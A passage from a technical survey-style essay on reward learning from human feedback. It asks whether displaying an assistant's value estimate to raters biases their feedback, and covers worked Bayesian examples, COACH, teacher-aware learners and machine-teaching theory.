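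Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested more directly whether information on the screen changes preferences. Their participants compared short clips of a vehicle moving around a grid, where it lost a point for each move and gained a point for each coin and 50 for reaching the goal. One can judge a clip by the points the vehicle collects or by how far its decisions fall short of the best available, and the two measures sometimes favour different clips. When the researchers displayed one of these measures, people's preferences followed it closely, whichever it was, even though the scoring rules stayed the same.

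Those numbers came from the true reward function, which the researchers had written themselves. A value estimate can be wrong, so people might follow it less readily or be misled by it. But Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wanted to bring people closer to the rule the learner assumes, and they succeeded, so an interface can reduce the mismatch as well as create it.

A distortion might be hard to notice afterwards. In the *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) experiments, annotators did not notice that someone had swapped their stated preferences for the opposite ones. Reward models trained on the unstable labels showed no visible change on standard measures of quality. A developer who added a display and then checked only those measures could miss the distortion.

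### A stale display and a live one

The brevity example gives an idea of how much damage to expect. The assistant is a literal learner that starts with probabilities of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70 on tastes of 2, 6 and 9, and the true taste is 6. Three users have the same taste but see different things.

One user opens a settings page, sees the estimate of 7.7, decides it is too high and gives the next three short answers a thumbs-down. The first thumbs-down lowers the estimate to 5.5, which is already slightly too low. The user doesn't know this, and the next two lower it to 3.7 and then 2.9. The user is acting on a stale display, one that no longer matches the learner's belief.

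Another user has a display that updates after every message. They press thumbs-down whenever the mean is above 6 and thumbs-up whenever it is below. The mean goes from 7.7 to 5.5, 7.0, 5.2, 6.3 and 5.1 as the presses alternate.

The last user is blind and rates five answers by taste alone. A user at 6 gives a thumbs-up 60 percent of the time, so the most likely result is three thumbs-up and two thumbs-down.

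| User | Messages | Belief in 2 | Belief in 6 (the truth) | Belief in 9 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stale display | 3 down | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 2.9 |
| Live display | 3 down, 2 up | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.08 | 5.1 |
| Blind | 2 down, 3 up | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 7.1 |

The harm here comes from the stale display, which leaves the assistant fairly confident (0.79) of a value that is wrong by four points. Two more presses of the same kind would raise that confidence to 0.94. This is bias in the sense defined earlier, because more such feedback makes the error worse. If the user went back to rating by taste, it would take about four ratings on average before 6 was again as likely as 2 in the assistant's estimate.

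The user with the live display violates the learner's assumption just as much, since every press is a reaction to the estimate, but this user can see each overshoot and reverse it. If the user continued indefinitely, about 58 percent of the presses would be thumbs-up. The assistant expects 60 percent from someone whose taste is 6, so it would settle on the right value despite being wrong about why the user presses the button.

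Blind feedback is also less dependable over five messages than the table suggests. The three-to-two split comes up only about a third of the time. Averaged over every possible set of five ratings, the assistant gives the true value a probability of 0.41 when the user is blind, compared with 0.64 every time when the user steers by a live display. But part of this advantage is specific to the assistant whose estimate was displayed. If a developer trained a second assistant on the same five messages, starting with equal odds on all three values, it would give the true value a probability of 0.52 with the live user's messages and an average of 0.51 with a blind user's.

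An invented example with three candidates can't show how large these effects are in real systems, but it suggests that the argument for hiding the estimate is too broad. The argument is strongest when the teacher can't see the effect of feedback already given, which may be common. Ji and Chen point out that systems trained on comparisons typically update their behaviour periodically, from batches of labels. A rater would see the same estimate throughout a batch, and might keep correcting an error that earlier labels had already dealt with.

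### How blind a teacher can be

Hiding the estimate also may not produce the literal teacher that the argument requires. The people who trained the virtual dogs never saw a value estimate, but their feedback still depended on the learner's state. MacGlashan and colleagues remark that a trainer would have to "peer inside" the learner to give feedback that matched the advantage function exactly, and that in practice trainers infer the policy by watching the learner. Similarly, a user who keeps getting one-line answers can guess that the assistant overrates brevity without seeing the 7.7.

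Such a user chooses feedback based on a guess about what the assistant has learned. People often guess badly what a learner believes, and a guess based on last week's answers is out of date in the same way as a stale display. But if the assistant adjusts its answers after every rating, those answers work as a rough live display. In either case, the teacher usually has some view of the learner already, so the developer is choosing how good that view is.

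How much a teacher can infer about the learner's value estimate depends on the kind of feedback. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) describe the usual arrangements in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*. A person who rates an agent has to watch it perform, and a person who compares two behaviours sees two that the agent produced. A demonstrator performs the task while the agent stores the examples for later, so a person can record demonstrations before the learner has any estimate to react to. This makes demonstrations the easiest feedback to collect blind.

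A developer could get closer to blind ratings by mixing clips from several versions of a system in random order, or by using new raters for each round so that nobody sees the system improve. A participant who had seen only the dog's third walk, and had been told nothing about the earlier ones, would have had little besides the task to judge it by. But raters could then no longer respond to progress. MacGlashan and colleagues note that behaviour analysts consider this kind of response essential and teach animal trainers to reward a clumsy step while it is still an improvement and punish the same step once the animal can do better.

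## The case for showing only to a learner that allows for it

When a teacher adapts feedback to the learner's progress, that feedback misleads a learner that doesn't know what the teacher was responding to. A developer can therefore keep showing the teacher the learner's value estimate, but design the display and the learner's inference together, so that the learner interprets each message as a response to both the objective and what the teacher saw.

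### Adding the display to the likelihood

A literal learner relies on $P(c \mid r)$, its model of how the teacher chooses feedback. If the teacher has seen a displayed estimate $e$, the learner needs $P(c \mid r, e)$ instead, and Bayes' rule becomes:

$$P(r \mid c, e) = \frac{P(c \mid r, e)\,P(r)}{\sum_{r'} P(c \mid r', e)\,P(r')}$$

The prior $P(r)$ stays the same, because the learner computed the display from its own belief and so learns nothing about the objective from it.

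Suppose the assistant in the brevity example knows that the user sees its mean estimate before each rating, and that they press thumbs-down when the estimate is above their taste and thumbs-up when it is below. The user's taste is 6, so they press thumbs-down at 7.7 and then thumbs-up at the new mean of 4.7.

| Taste for brevity | Belief before | Chance of a thumbs-down at 7.7 | Belief after | Chance of a thumbs-up at 4.7 | Belief after |
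|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The thumbs-down rules out 9, because a user at 9 would find 7.7 too low. A user at 2 and a user at 6 would both find 7.7 too high, so it takes the next press to tell them apart. The literal learner, given the same kind of live display, had given the true value a probability of only 0.64 after five presses.

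This speed depends on the user never making a mistake. If a user at 9 pressed the wrong button once, the assistant would permanently rule out the truth. An assistant that expects one mistake in ten presses is safer but slower. If the user makes no mistakes, its probability for 6 rises to 0.53, 0.69 and then 0.91 over three presses.

The assistant also has to record which estimate was on the screen. The user with the stale display pressed thumbs-down three times while it showed 7.7, which left the literal learner 79 percent sure that the user's taste was 2. An assistant that knows the display was stale learns nothing from the second and third presses and stays 67 percent sure that the taste is 6. But if it wrongly assumes that the user saw 4.7 before the second press, it becomes certain that the taste is 2.

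### Signals that a literal learner misses

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* puts the robot's belief $b$ into the likelihood in a similar way. Leaving out the state of the world and the robot's latest action, the formula is:

$$P(a \mid r, b) \propto \exp(\beta\, Q(a, b; r))$$

$Q(a, b; r)$ is the most reward the human and robot can expect to earn together if the human takes action $a$ while the robot believes $b$. An action can therefore be worth taking because it corrects the robot's belief. The model treats the human's errors in judging $b$ as random noise, and showing the human $b$ could reduce them.

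In one simulated example, a human wants soup but the robot thinks they want salad. On the second turn, the human waits. Someone who wanted salad would have used that turn to add spinach, so a robot that allows for teaching infers soup. A robot that takes the same actions literally fails to make the soup. With four possible recipes and a fairly reliable human, the team succeeded 97 percent of the time when the human taught and the robot allowed for it, compared with 46 percent when neither did. With a very unreliable human, the figures were 29 and 24 percent.

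A literal learner may be unable to learn the truth quickly however carefully the person acts. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, call this limit an inference ceiling. In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. A literal robot assumes that someone who wants A always places their block at the side, and that someone who wants B does so half the time. If its initial probability for A is $b$, a block at the side raises it to:

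$$\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

If $b$ is 0.2, the result is only 0.33, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes B. If the person starts with a block on top instead, the robot becomes sure of B and completes it with a block at the side. Whenever $b$ is below one third, a person who wants A cannot get it.

A teacher-aware robot infers that a block at the side means A, because someone who wanted B would have put their block on top. Putting it at the side might lead the robot to add another beside it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this kind of reasoning identifies the goal in one step if the person makes almost no errors and every goal has its own signal that the person can send without any loss.

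In this example the right signal is the same whatever the robot believes, so the person would gain nothing from a display. But the user in the brevity example needs one, because the right button depends on whether the estimate is 7.7 or 4.7.

### COACH: feedback as a comparison with current behaviour

MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) for the state-dependent feedback they had found in their virtual-dog experiment. COACH treats each signal as a judgement of whether an action was better or worse than the agent's current policy.

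The agent first chooses an action $a$ in situation $s$ with probability $\pi_\theta(s,a)$, where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers that determine its policy. The trainer then gives feedback $f$, which can be positive or negative. The agent works out which change to $\theta$ would make that action more likely, and makes this change in proportion to $f$, or the opposite change if $f$ is negative:

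$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(s,a)}{\pi_\theta(s,a)}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Dividing by $\pi_\theta(s,a)$ corrects for the agent trying some actions more often than others. On average, these steps improve the policy if $f$ equals the advantage function. Similar algorithms use a second component, called a critic, to estimate the advantage, but in COACH the trainer does this job.

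In the earlier three-action example, the middle action gets +1 at first and −1 once the agent has improved. A learner that averaged these scores would get zero. COACH uses the +1 to move away from the worst action and the −1 to stay with the best.

The version of COACH for robots credits feedback to what the robot was doing 0.2 seconds earlier, to allow for the trainer's reaction time. It also keeps a fading record of earlier actions so that one reward can reinforce a whole sequence. In one test, the trainer taught a wheeled robot to follow a ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and gave it one large reward. The robot then went to the cylinder without the ball. It learned this and four other behaviours in under two minutes each with COACH, but learned only the three simplest with TAMER. The trainer was one of the researchers, so the test can't show how well COACH works with ordinary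 users.

The feedback can be very coarse. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), the trainer's signal is only −1, 0 or 1, which gives the direction of each step but little information about its size.

A learner may not need to know whether its trainer is reacting to its current policy. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that the original COACH can settle on a poor policy because it ignores how much the task discounts later rewards. They proved that a corrected version converges under three kinds of feedback: the immediate reward for an action, a 1 or 0 for whether it was the action the trainer wanted, and its advantage. Only the advantage depends on the learner's current policy.

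This result weakens the claim that the display and the inference have to be designed together. But the proofs assume that the trainer gives one of these kinds of feedback exactly and consistently, and the virtual-dog ratings only partly fitted the advantage function. COACH also adjusts the policy directly without forming a value estimate, so an overseer can watch how the agent behaves but can't inspect what it has concluded about their values.

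### Learning from the feedback a teacher did not choose

*Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) develops a method suited to a learner that holds an estimate. The teacher picks one example at a time from a small batch, after the learner reports its current prediction for every example in the batch. The learner then learns from the chosen example in the ordinary way, and learns a little more by comparing it with the ones the teacher passed over.

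Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, adapted the method to a game in which three robot scouts cross an unknown map. The user knows how much four goals matter: saving time, investigating bombs, exploring and collecting resources. The scouts start by giving each goal a weight of 0.25 and share one estimate. Each round of learning has five steps:

1. Each scout proposes the route that looks best under the current weights.
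2. The user accepts or rejects each of the three proposals, which makes eight responses possible.
3. The scouts take a literal step. They assume that the user is more likely to accept a route the better it serves the user's goals, and adjust the weights to make the actual response more likely.
4. They simulate the literal step for all eight responses, and assume that the user favours the responses that would bring the weights closest to the truth.
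5. They take a second step, based on how the actual response differs from the average of all eight, counting the likelier ones more heavily.

If $w$ is the current estimate, $w^*$ the true weights and $m$ the user's response, the assumption in the fourth step is:

$$q(m \mid w, w^*) \propto \exp\left(-\beta\, \lVert w + \eta\, g(m) - w^* \rVert^2\right)$$

Here $g(m)$ is the direction of the literal step, $\eta$ sets its size, and $\beta$ measures how strongly the user favours helpful responses. The formula has the same form as $P(c \mid r, e)$, with the current estimate $w$ in place of the display $e$. The full update is:

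$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \eta\, g(m) + 2\beta\eta^2\left(g(m) - \mathbb{E}_q[g]\right)$$

The last term is the second step, and $\mathbb{E}_q[g]$ is the weighted average over all eight responses. At $\beta = 0$ the term disappears and the learner is literal. The scouts don't know $w^*$, so they use the result of their literal step instead. They also rescale the weights to sum to one.

The proposals also show the user the scouts' current value estimate. If all three routes avoid the bombs, a user who cares about bombs can see that the scouts have given them too little weight. The scouts could have learned more from each answer by proposing the routes they were least sure about, but those routes would have given the user a worse picture of the estimate.

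The 2021 paper tested whether the inference helps when people can see what the learner believes. Twenty students each taught a reward map to a literal learner and to a teacher-aware one, in random order. A map had 25 squares, each good, bad or neutral. The students saw the learner's current reward map throughout, and in each round they chose the most helpful of ten arrows showing which way to go from a square. The teacher-aware learner ended closer to the true rewards and collected more reward. This advantage disappeared when Yuan and colleagues replaced the students with a program that chose arrows at random.

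Because both learners had the same display, the difference came from the inference. But every student saw the display, so the experiment can't show whether the teacher-aware learner needed it. The 2022 user study varied what people saw but kept the learner the same. To test whether a display helps a teacher-aware learner more than a literal one, researchers would need to vary both the display and the learner in the same experiment.

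### Changing the teacher to fit the learner

A developer can also keep the learner as it is and persuade people to give the kind of feedback it is designed for. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways to move people towards judging the vehicle clips by points or by regret, their term for the shortfall from the best decisions.

The researchers first showed groups of about 40 people one measure beside each clip, without telling them to use it. They called this the "privileged" condition. They then trained groups of ten to calculate a measure and choose by it, with worked examples and corrected practice, and showed no measure during the real comparisons. Finally, they changed only the question for groups of nine. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", these groups saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

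The table gives the share of choices that agreed with the intended measure.

| Intervention | Intended measure | Control group | Treated group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the measure | Points | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Showing the measure | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Points | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new task | Points | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a new task | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
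| Changing the question | Points | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Changing the question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Showing people a measure and training them to use points both had large effects. Training in regret did not carry over to a new task involving a spaceship. People trained in regret found it harder to concentrate than those trained in points and felt less able to calculate their measure, which suggests the lesson was too demanding. They may also have had less room to improve, since the control group's choices already agreed with regret 73 percent of the time. Changing the question had a modest effect for points and none for regret. In a version of the game with random teleportation, a question meant to promote a third measure shifted people significantly towards regret instead.

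Better agreement did not always produce a better learner. People trained to choose by points did so, but the reward functions learned from their choices performed poorly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspected that the data contained too few comparisons in which one clip reached the goal early, and adding 50 artificial ones improved the results.

The same people rated their agreement with the rule only 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for those trained in regret. The researchers wanted to change how people express their objective without changing the objective itself. But when people apply a rule they only half accept, their answers may reflect how well they learned the rule rather than what they want.

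### When the learner supplies the numbers

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call the privileged condition a proof of concept because its numbers were calculated from the true reward function, which no real learner has. If the numbers had come from the learner's own estimate, people who followed them would have given that estimate back to the learner as if it were new evidence.

In the brevity example, suppose the assistant displays the rating it expects, a thumbs-up, and the user goes along with it five times. A literal learner's probability that the user's taste is 9 rises from 0.70 to 0.96, although the true taste is 6 and the user has added no information.

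A user can cause this error even by copying the display only some of the time. A user at 6 who copies half the time and otherwise rates by taste presses thumbs-up 80 percent of the time. A literal learner predicts 60 percent for a user at 6 and 90 percent for a user at 9. Over many ratings, 80 percent fits 9 better than 6, so the learner settles on 9, the wrong value.

A learner given the user's copying rate would predict 80 percent thumbs-up from a user at 6 and 95 percent from a user at 9, so its estimate would settle at 6. It would give less weight to a thumbs-up, which the user might have copied, but full weight to a thumbs-down, which someone copying this display would never press. But if the user always copied, a thumbs-up would be equally likely whatever their taste, and no method of inference could recover that taste.

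The learner therefore needs information about whether people correct the estimate they are shown or copy it. A developer could measure this by hiding the estimate for a random share of ratings and checking how much more often people agree with it when they can see it.

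## When knowing the learner's state shortens teaching, in theory

Showing overseers the value estimate can bias their feedback, and a learner that corrects for this has to know how people react to the display. Whether the display is worth these drawbacks depends partly on how much it speeds up teaching. Machine teaching, a branch of computer science that looks for the shortest lesson that will teach a given learner a given target, has exact answers for simple learners. In several standard cases, watching the learner does not shorten the lesson.

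### Two examples for a threshold

The field's basic measure is the teaching dimension, the smallest number of examples that rules out every hypothesis but the right one. Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Teaching a black-box learner*, credit this model of teaching to Goldman and Kearns (1995) and, independently, to Shinohara and Miyano (1991). It assumes a version-space learner, which keeps every hypothesis that fits all the examples so far (its version space) and discards the rest. If $\mathcal{H}(Z)$ is the version space after a set of examples $Z$, the teaching dimension of the target $h^*$ is:

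$$\mathrm{TD}(h^*) = \min_{Z} |Z| \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathcal{H}(Z) = \{h^*\}$$

Liu and Zhu (2015), in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, illustrate this with thresholds on the numbers 1 to 10. Suppose the numbers are the lengths of an assistant's answers in sentences, and a user finds an answer too long once it reaches some threshold. There are eleven possible thresholds, from 1 (every answer is too long) to 11 (none is). The two labels "eight sentences is fine" and "nine is too long" are enough to identify a threshold of 9. A threshold at either end of the scale needs only one label. For example, a user who accepts ten sentences must have a threshold of 11.

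An assistant that could only ask "is this too long?" might need four questions without a teacher, because three yes-or-no answers can distinguish only eight possibilities. It needs at most two labels from a teacher, even if answers could be a million sentences long.

These two labels work whatever the assistant currently believes, so a display could save the user at most two labels, and only if the assistant already knew part of the answer.

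The teaching dimension depends on how the learner chooses among the hypotheses that fit the labels it has seen. On a continuous scale, no finite set of labels isolates a single threshold for a version-space learner. But Liu and Zhu point out that a support vector machine again needs only two labels, because it puts the boundary midway between the nearest examples with opposite labels.

### When watching the learner saves nothing

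Chen, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Role of Adaptivity in Machine Teaching*, asked when a teacher benefits from observing the learner between examples. Their learner keeps a version space but also holds one current hypothesis $h_t$, its best guess. After each example, it moves to the hypothesis it most prefers among those that remain:

$$h_{t+1} \in \arg\min_{h' \in \mathcal{H}_{t+1}} \sigma(h'; h_t)$$

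The preference function $\sigma(h'; h_t)$ scores each hypothesis $h'$ for a learner whose current guess is $h_t$, and the learner prefers hypotheses with lower scores. If several hypotheses tie for the lowest score, the learner may pick any of them.

Chen and colleagues compare two teachers. Both know the target, the preference function and the learner's first guess. The adaptive teacher also sees the learner's current guess before choosing each example, while the non-adaptive teacher gets no information after the start. The adaptivity gain is how many fewer examples the adaptive teacher needs in the worst case, when the learner breaks every tie in the least helpful way.

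Chen and colleagues prove that knowing the learner's current guess does not shorten teaching whenever the learner's preferences don't depend on that guess. To be sure of success, the teacher has to eliminate every other hypothesis that the learner likes at least as much as the target. If preferences are fixed, these hypotheses are the same whatever the learner's current guess is.

With no preferences at all, the list contains every wrong hypothesis, and the cost is the ordinary teaching dimension. With fixed preferences the list may be shorter, and its cost is the preference-based teaching dimension:

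$$\min_{Z} |Z| \quad \text{such that} \quad \sigma(h; \cdot) > \sigma(h^*; \cdot) \ \text{ for every other } h \in \mathcal{H}(Z)$$

Suppose the assistant always guesses the lowest threshold that fits. Once the user accepts an eight-sentence answer, the thresholds 9, 10 and 11 remain. The assistant picks 9, so teaching takes one label. The user needs fewer labels because they know how the assistant guesses, and they don't need to see the guess itself.

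Worst-case analysis leaves out one benefit of observing the learner. A learner that breaks ties at random will sometimes reach the target early, and only a teacher who can see this knows to stop. A non-adaptive lesson lacks this benefit, but a developer can prepare it in advance. *Near-Optimally Teaching the Crowd to Classify* (2014) focuses on non-adaptive lessons because they are typically easier to use in practice.

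### Where watching saves a great deal

Learners often revise a guess by adjusting it slightly, so their next guess depends on their current one. Chen and colleagues call this preference for nearby guesses "local" and study two examples.

In the first, each hypothesis is one or two rectangles on a grid, and each example marks a cell as inside or outside the target. The learner prefers to keep the same number of rectangles and to move as few edges as possible. Suppose its guess is two rectangles and the target is only the first. The teacher must eliminate the second by marking cells as outside the target.

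Let the second rectangle be a strip of 64 cells. The adaptive teacher marks a cell in the middle, and the learner moves one edge to exclude it. The learner may keep either the left or the right part, since both take one move. The teacher sees which part the learner kept, marks its middle, and repeats this. Each example at least halves the strip, so seven are enough. The non-adaptive teacher can't see which part the learner kept, and in the worst case has to mark all 64 cells.

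The non-adaptive teacher therefore searches one cell at a time while the adaptive teacher does a binary search. In general, the ratio of their costs grows at least in proportion to

$$\frac{|h_0|}{\log |h_0|}$$

where $|h_0|$ is the number of cells inside the learner's first guess. There is no upper limit to this ratio, so a display could in principle make teaching any number of times faster.

The gain is smaller in the second example. The learner's guess is a point on an $n$-by-$n$ lattice, and the teacher can only say that a point is not the target. When the teacher rules out the learner's current point, the learner moves to the nearest remaining point, preferring larger coordinates to break ties. To guide it from $(2,2)$ to $(7,7)$, either teacher has to rule out the ten points it passes through. The non-adaptive teacher also has to block one alternative at every step to keep the learner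 on a single planned path, so it needs at least 20 examples. The adaptive teacher lets the learner choose its own path and blocks a point only when the next move might overshoot, so it needs at most 15. The saving grows in proportion to $n$, but stays at about a quarter of the examples.

Seeing the learner's current guess shortens teaching only if the learner's preferences are local and some of them tie. If preferences aren't local, how the learner broke a tie doesn't affect what it does next. If there are no ties, each guess follows from the previous one and the latest example, so the teacher can work out the current guess without seeing it. Cicalese, Filho and colleagues (2020), in *Teaching with Limited Information on the Learner’s Behaviour*, also found that interactive teaching can have better guarantees when learners move smoothly to nearby hypotheses.

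In Chen and colleagues' simulations, the adaptive teacher's advantage depended on the task. On a 15-by-15 grid, it always did best, but by a large margin only when the learner began with two rectangles and the target had one. In the other three combinations of one and two rectangles, non-adaptive lessons also worked well.

They then tested the theory on people, who played the learner while a program taught them. Most of the 215 participants kept the same number of rectangles when they could, and they favoured small changes. This fits the assumed preferences, although the interface may have encouraged small changes by letting people drag the edges of their old rectangles. In a second test with 200 participants, the adaptive program needed fewer examples than a program that picked cells at random or one that ignored the learner's preferences. The gain was again largest when learners had to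 go from two rectangles to one.

Unlike the teachers it was compared with, the adaptive program in this test had both a model of how people tend to revise their guesses and access to the guesses themselves. Chen and colleagues left out a non-adaptive teacher given the learner's preferences, because its prepared lesson may fail if a learner departs from those preferences even once. The results therefore can't show how much seeing the guesses helped by itself.

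### A learner the teacher can simulate

Chen and colleagues apply the point about ties to learners in general. If a learner's update rule is deterministic, and the teacher knows the rule and the starting point, the teacher can simulate the learner and never needs to observe it, so the adaptivity gain is zero.

Bayes' rule is deterministic too, so the human in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' office-supplies game can calculate the robot's estimate without a display. Few users of a real assistant could do the same, and a rater whose labels are pooled with thousands of other people's can't do it without seeing those labels. A display would give such people an estimate that they lack the time or information to calculate.

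A predictable learner serves the same purpose. *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners* (2018) observes that an efficient teacher must be able to model the learner, and concludes that designers should make interactive systems understandable and predictable.

A formula from decision theory states the general condition. Let $s$ be the learner's state, $K$ what the teacher already knows, and $T(c, s)$ the number of examples that teaching will take if the teacher next gives example $c$ to a learner in state $s$. The saving that the teacher can expect from seeing $s$ before choosing $c$ is:

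$$\min_{c}\, \mathbb{E}\left[T(c,s) \mid K\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{c}\, T(c,s) \mid K\right]$$

This is zero if $K$ already determines $s$, as it does when the teacher can simulate the learner, or if the same example is best in every state the teacher considers possible, as with the two labels for a threshold. A display therefore helps only if the teacher is uncertain or wrong about the learner's state and knowing the true state would change the lesson.

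The formula uses the teacher's own probabilities, so a teacher who is confident but wrong about the learner's state will calculate a saving of zero. For example, someone who is sure the assistant shares their taste sees no reason to open the settings page, though they may be the person it would help most.

### Being wrong about the learner

Melo, Guerra and Lopes (2018), in *Interactive Optimal Teaching with Unknown Learners*, worked out the cost of a wrong guess for a learner that estimates a number by averaging. The learner starts with an estimate $m_0$, to which it gives as much weight as $k$ examples. After one example $x$, its new estimate is $(k m_0 + x)/(k+1)$. A teacher who knows $m_0$ and $k$ can make the learner exactly right in one step by choosing:

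$$x = (k+1)\,m^* - k\,m_0$$

Suppose an assistant of this kind starts at 7.7 with $k = 1$, and the true value $m^*$, the user's taste, is 6. The user should report 4.3, because the average of 7.7 and 4.3 is 6.

If the teacher wrongly believes that the learner starts at $\hat m_0$, the first example misses, and the teacher then repeats the true value without knowing that anything is wrong. After $n$ examples, the remaining error is:

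$$\frac{k}{k+n}\,(m_0 - \hat m_0)$$

A user who assumes that the assistant already agrees with them will report 6 every time. The assistant's error falls from 1.7 to 0.85 after one report and is still 0.17 after nine. Melo and colleagues show that asking the learner for its estimate before each example removes most of this delay, even if the answers are noisy. In one simulation, a teacher that asked needed 4 examples to reach the accuracy that one that didn't ask reached after 20.

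In another test by the same researchers, 62 engineering students estimated the average rent of a one-bedroom apartment in an unnamed American city. The students guessed, saw a rent and guessed again, for up to 30 rounds. One program computed each rent from the latest guess, another used only the first three guesses, and a third picked rents at random around the true average. Students taught by the first program had significantly smaller errors after both 8 and 30 rounds. Those taught by the second did only a little better than those shown random rents.

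This comes close to directly testing a display of the learner's estimate, since the programs differed mainly in whether they kept seeing it. But the teacher was a program and the learners were people, the reverse of reward learning. The method also relies on messages that are false if taken alone. A report of 4.3 is useful only to an assistant whose current estimate is 7.7, and would mislead any other system trained on it.

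Some mistakes about a learner harm teaching more than others. In *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge*, Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues (2020) studied a learner that gives each hypothesis a score and multiplies that score by $1 - \eta$, where $\eta$ is its learning rate, whenever an example contradicts the hypothesis. They prove that wrong guesses about the starting scores do limited harm. If the teacher's guess for every hypothesis is within 20 percent of the true starting score, the learner's final error is at most 1.5 times what the teacher intended.

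No such limit exists for mistakes about the learning rate. Suppose a teacher wants to cut a wrong hypothesis to 1 percent of its original score and believes that each example removes 90 percent of its remaining score. The teacher would stop after two examples. If each example removes only half, the hypothesis still has 25 percent of its original score at that point. Devidze and colleagues prove that for any size of mistake about $\eta$, some tasks leave the learner with an error of at least one half. They found that stopping at the wrong time was the main cause of failure, and they suggest basing the decision to stop on the learner's observed progress. A single look at the starting estimate would not let a teacher do this, but a display that updates after every message would, because it also shows how fast the learner learns.

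The guarantee about starting scores also fails if the teacher gives no weight at all to a hypothesis that the learner takes seriously. People in Aboody and colleagues' experiment made this kind of mistake when they failed to foresee that learners would consider the distance between blocks. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that if the teacher doesn't know which hypotheses the learner can entertain, and can't interact with it, no lesson beats random examples. *Learner-aware Teaching* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion for a learner that has its own constraints on how it may behave. A teacher who doesn't know the constraints and gets no feedback can generally do no better than one who ignores them.

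### Teaching a reward function

The same division between prepared and adaptive lessons appears in inverse reinforcement learning, where the examples are demonstrations. Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the smallest set of demonstrations that teaches a learner to behave as well as its teacher. Many reward functions lead to the same behaviour, so the learner only has to find one from this group, which they call the behavioural equivalence class.

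They assume that reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights $w$. When an expert takes action $a$ in state $s$ instead of some other action $b$, the learner can infer that:

$$w \cdot \left(\mu^{(s,a)} - \mu^{(s,b)}\right) \ge 0$$

Here $\mu^{(s,a)}$ is the expected total of each feature the expert encounters after taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later features discounted. Each inequality splits the space of possible weights in two and keeps one side. A few of these inequalities form the boundary of the equivalence class, and a good lesson is a small set of demonstrations that together produce all the boundary inequalities.

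Their algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), repeatedly picks the demonstration that adds the most missing cuts. In 20 random grid worlds, it chose about 17 single-step demonstrations on average, and the learner then took a wrong action in fewer than 1 percent of states. An earlier method picks demonstrations that shrink the volume of remaining reward functions, the quantity Larian and colleagues used in 2026 to compare kinds of feedback. It stopped after 5 to 8 demonstrations, and the learner took a wrong action in 19 to 31 percent of states. The volume can fall to zero while a family of wrong reward functions remains, for instance when an expert demonstrates two equally good actions from the same state.

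SCOT does not use the learner's belief. Like the two labels for a threshold, its demonstrations are meant to work from any starting point, as long as they contain no errors and the learner considers them all together.

Many learners instead take one demonstration at a time and adjust their weights a little after each. Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2019) designed a teacher for such learners in *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It always picks the demonstration that will bring the learner's weights closest to the target. Under certain conditions, the number of demonstrations needed for an error of $\epsilon$ grows only as $\log(1/\epsilon)$, so each halving of the error takes about the same number of extra demonstrations. This teacher knows the learner's weights at all times, but because the updates are deterministic, it could also calculate them from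 the starting weights and the update rule.

Seeing the learner's current behaviour can make up for not knowing its update rule. Yengera, Devidze and colleagues (2021), in *Curriculum Design for Teaching via Demonstrations*, use a teacher that picks the demonstration $\xi$ with the largest value of:

$$\prod_{\tau} \frac{\pi^{E}(a_\tau \mid s_\tau)}{\pi^{L}(a_\tau \mid s_\tau)}$$

The top of the fraction is the probability that the expert would take each step of the demonstration, and the bottom is the probability that the learner would. The teacher therefore shows the demonstration that is most likely for the expert relative to how likely it is for the learner. Yengera and colleagues prove that for one common type of learner, the error shrinks by a roughly constant factor with each demonstration.

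Zayanov, Melo and Lopes (2023), in *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback*, measured how teaching changes when the teacher sees less of the learner. In their simulation, a learner drives on 40 short roads with hazards such as stones and pedestrians. It starts with random weights that the teacher doesn't know. The table shows the average number of demonstrations, over 16 runs, that each teacher needed to bring the learner's reward within a given distance of the best possible reward.

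| What the teacher sees or does | Within 2 | Within 1 | Within 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees nothing, picks demonstrations at random | 16 | 36 | 96 |
| Sees one drive per demonstration, on a random road | 13 | 25 | 49 |
| Sees one drive per demonstration, on a road it picks | 8 | 19 | 46 |
| Sees one drive, but treats old drives as current | 31 | 54 | 102 |
| Sees the learner's exact policy | 5 | 11 | 27 |

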